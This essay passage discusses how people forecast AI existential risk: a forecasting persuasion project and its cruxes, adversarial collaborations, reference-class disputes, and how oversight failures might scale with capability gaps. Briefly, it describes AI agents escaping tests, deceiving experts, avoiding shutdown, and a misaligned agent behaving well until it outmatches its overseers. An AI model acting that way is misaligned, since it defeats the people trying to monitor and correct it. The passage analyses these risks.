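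The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project had to make this kind of prediction. One question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. A worried participant whom the report calls Yael put the risk of existential catastrophe at 22.9 per cent. Yael would raise this to 30.5 per cent if the answer was yes and lower it to 19.4 per cent if it was no. These figures imply that Yael thinks a yes is only about 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. For a sceptic called Blake the ratio is about 1.1, so both expected this evidence to be much weaker than the threefold evidence in the example.

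Participants disagreed about whether the evidence would raise or lower the risk. Some of the worried group thought a yes answer would *reduce* it, because it would alarm governments and show that the tests worked. Another question was about proof that a leading model could deceive human experts for a sustained period. A worried participant called Zoe would lower the estimate from 21 to 18 per cent after such proof.

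Weighting also can't correct a list that leaves out the right class. In the example, five independent pieces of threefold evidence would raise the estimate to 59.8 per cent, but no amount of evidence could raise it above 60. If the true chance is 90 per cent, or 1 per cent, the method will assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

The starting weights are a guess as well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a die with some of its faces hidden. If one face certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, a person with no grounds for weighting the classes equally could report a range of 5 to 60 per cent. The range is less convenient than a single figure of 32.5 per cent, but it doesn't rely on the guess that the weights are equal.

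### Bringing opponents together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together. Isch and colleagues surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About a third said that somebody had changed their mind, a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Some collaborators learned under what conditions each side's theory held. That would be a good result in a dispute about which features matter.

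These scholars were probably luckier than most, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey. Psychologists can also usually run the experiment they are arguing about.

People who disagree about AI have found it hard to persuade one another. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

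Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up project for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the experts who made up the worried group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

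The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups stayed so far apart, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

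The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, preferably known by 2030, would change their minds. The question about METR was the best at bringing the groups together. For Yael and Blake, a typical pair, the answer should on average narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. (OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, but the question requires all three abilities and a finding by METR or a similar group.) Many other questions mattered to only one side. For example, a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted would cut the median worried participant's estimate from 25 to 2 per cent but would not change the sceptics'.

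Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the remaining disagreement was about reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but their starting points led them to disagree about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, and for the worried group, it was the claim that this species will survive alongside something smarter.

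The project involved only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most people would respond. Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, using a method that needs no cooperation from the people who disagree. They looked for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. LeCun and Yampolskiy had seven disagreements, three of which were roots. The other four would disappear if the two agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

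One of the remaining root disagreements is about a reference class. Yampolskiy denies that the history of successful countermeasures that LeCun cites applies to failures from which nobody can recover. More examples of successful countermeasures wouldn't help settle this unless some of them involved such a failure. On existential risk generally, Koçak and colleagues found that current facts were the root disagreement only about half as often as they would have expected from how often speakers cited facts.

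Speakers can also leave the point they disagree about unstated. Across all the topics, 76 per cent of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Language models filled in these premises and may sometimes have guessed wrong. Two speakers might have cleared up some of the disagreements by talking in person.

Another approach is to compare the two sides' forecasting records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

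This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, at least for AI's abilities. It is weak evidence about whether people can control a very capable AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions about 2030 to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

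### AI's own record

The best reference class for the next AI system may be the systems before it. People built those too, and could test and reset them, so this comparison avoids several disanalogies that weaken the older comparisons. There are also many more cases. Gray Swan alone has tested 20 models for cheating. Anyone with a theory about AI can predict how the next model will do on such a test and find out within months whether the prediction was right.

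The main objection is that all these cases involve small capability gaps, or large ones in only a few fields. Success at controlling such systems may not carry over to an AI that outperforms its overseers at nearly everything. An example with invented numbers shows how the same results can support very different predictions about larger gaps. Suppose we could measure the gap in steps, and overseers missed 2 per cent of an agent's serious violations at a gap of one step, 4 per cent at two and 8 per cent at three. If the rate keeps doubling, they will miss 64 per cent at six steps. But if researchers ran 500 trials at each gap, the true rate at three steps could easily be 6 per cent, so the results also fit a straight line that reaches only 12 per cent at six steps.

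The agent's behaviour might also change at some point, and we couldn't predict that from any curve. One of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project argued that a system can copy human behaviour across its training data without copying the thinking behind it, and then act differently in a new situation. Anthropic's experiments on alignment training show that training can carry over to new situations well or badly. A misaligned AI, like the rebellious general, might also keep a clean record until it was strong enough to gain from behaving badly.

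Some of the sceptics replied that large capability gaps will grow out of small ones. One expected future systems to descend from earlier AIs, learn from human data and "grow up" with human values, so we could learn something about each generation from the one before. A worried participant, asked for the sceptics' best arguments, added that an AI far ahead of people need not be far ahead of other AIs. If progress is smooth, many other AIs would be nearly as capable and might have reasons to stop it. Both arguments depend on AI improving steadily, and the second also requires that the other AIs don't side with the most capable one.

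A more practical reply is that researchers can create larger gaps now by weakening the overseer, and they already study weaker models supervising stronger ones. This resembles the test with child rulers and has the same limit, because it lowers the overseer's ability without raising the agent's. But unlike historians, researchers can vary both. They could pair an overseer at level 1 with an agent at level 4, then 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, keeping the gap at three levels. If the overseers miss about the same share of violations each time, that share seems to depend on the gap, and a weak overseer with today's best model is a reasonable stand-in for people overseeing a future one. If they miss more as both sides improve, the stand-in understates the future risk.

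Developers could also increase capability one step at a time. Before training each more capable model, they would publish how often they expect their overseers to miss a violation, and they would stop if the actual rate was clearly higher. Several correct predictions in a row would be a good reason to trust the next one, though not one made ten steps ahead. The method works only if AI improves in small enough steps, the overseers can later discover what they missed, and people can repair the damage from a wrong prediction. An agent that is deliberately waiting for a larger gap between its capabilities and its overseers' could pass every step until then.
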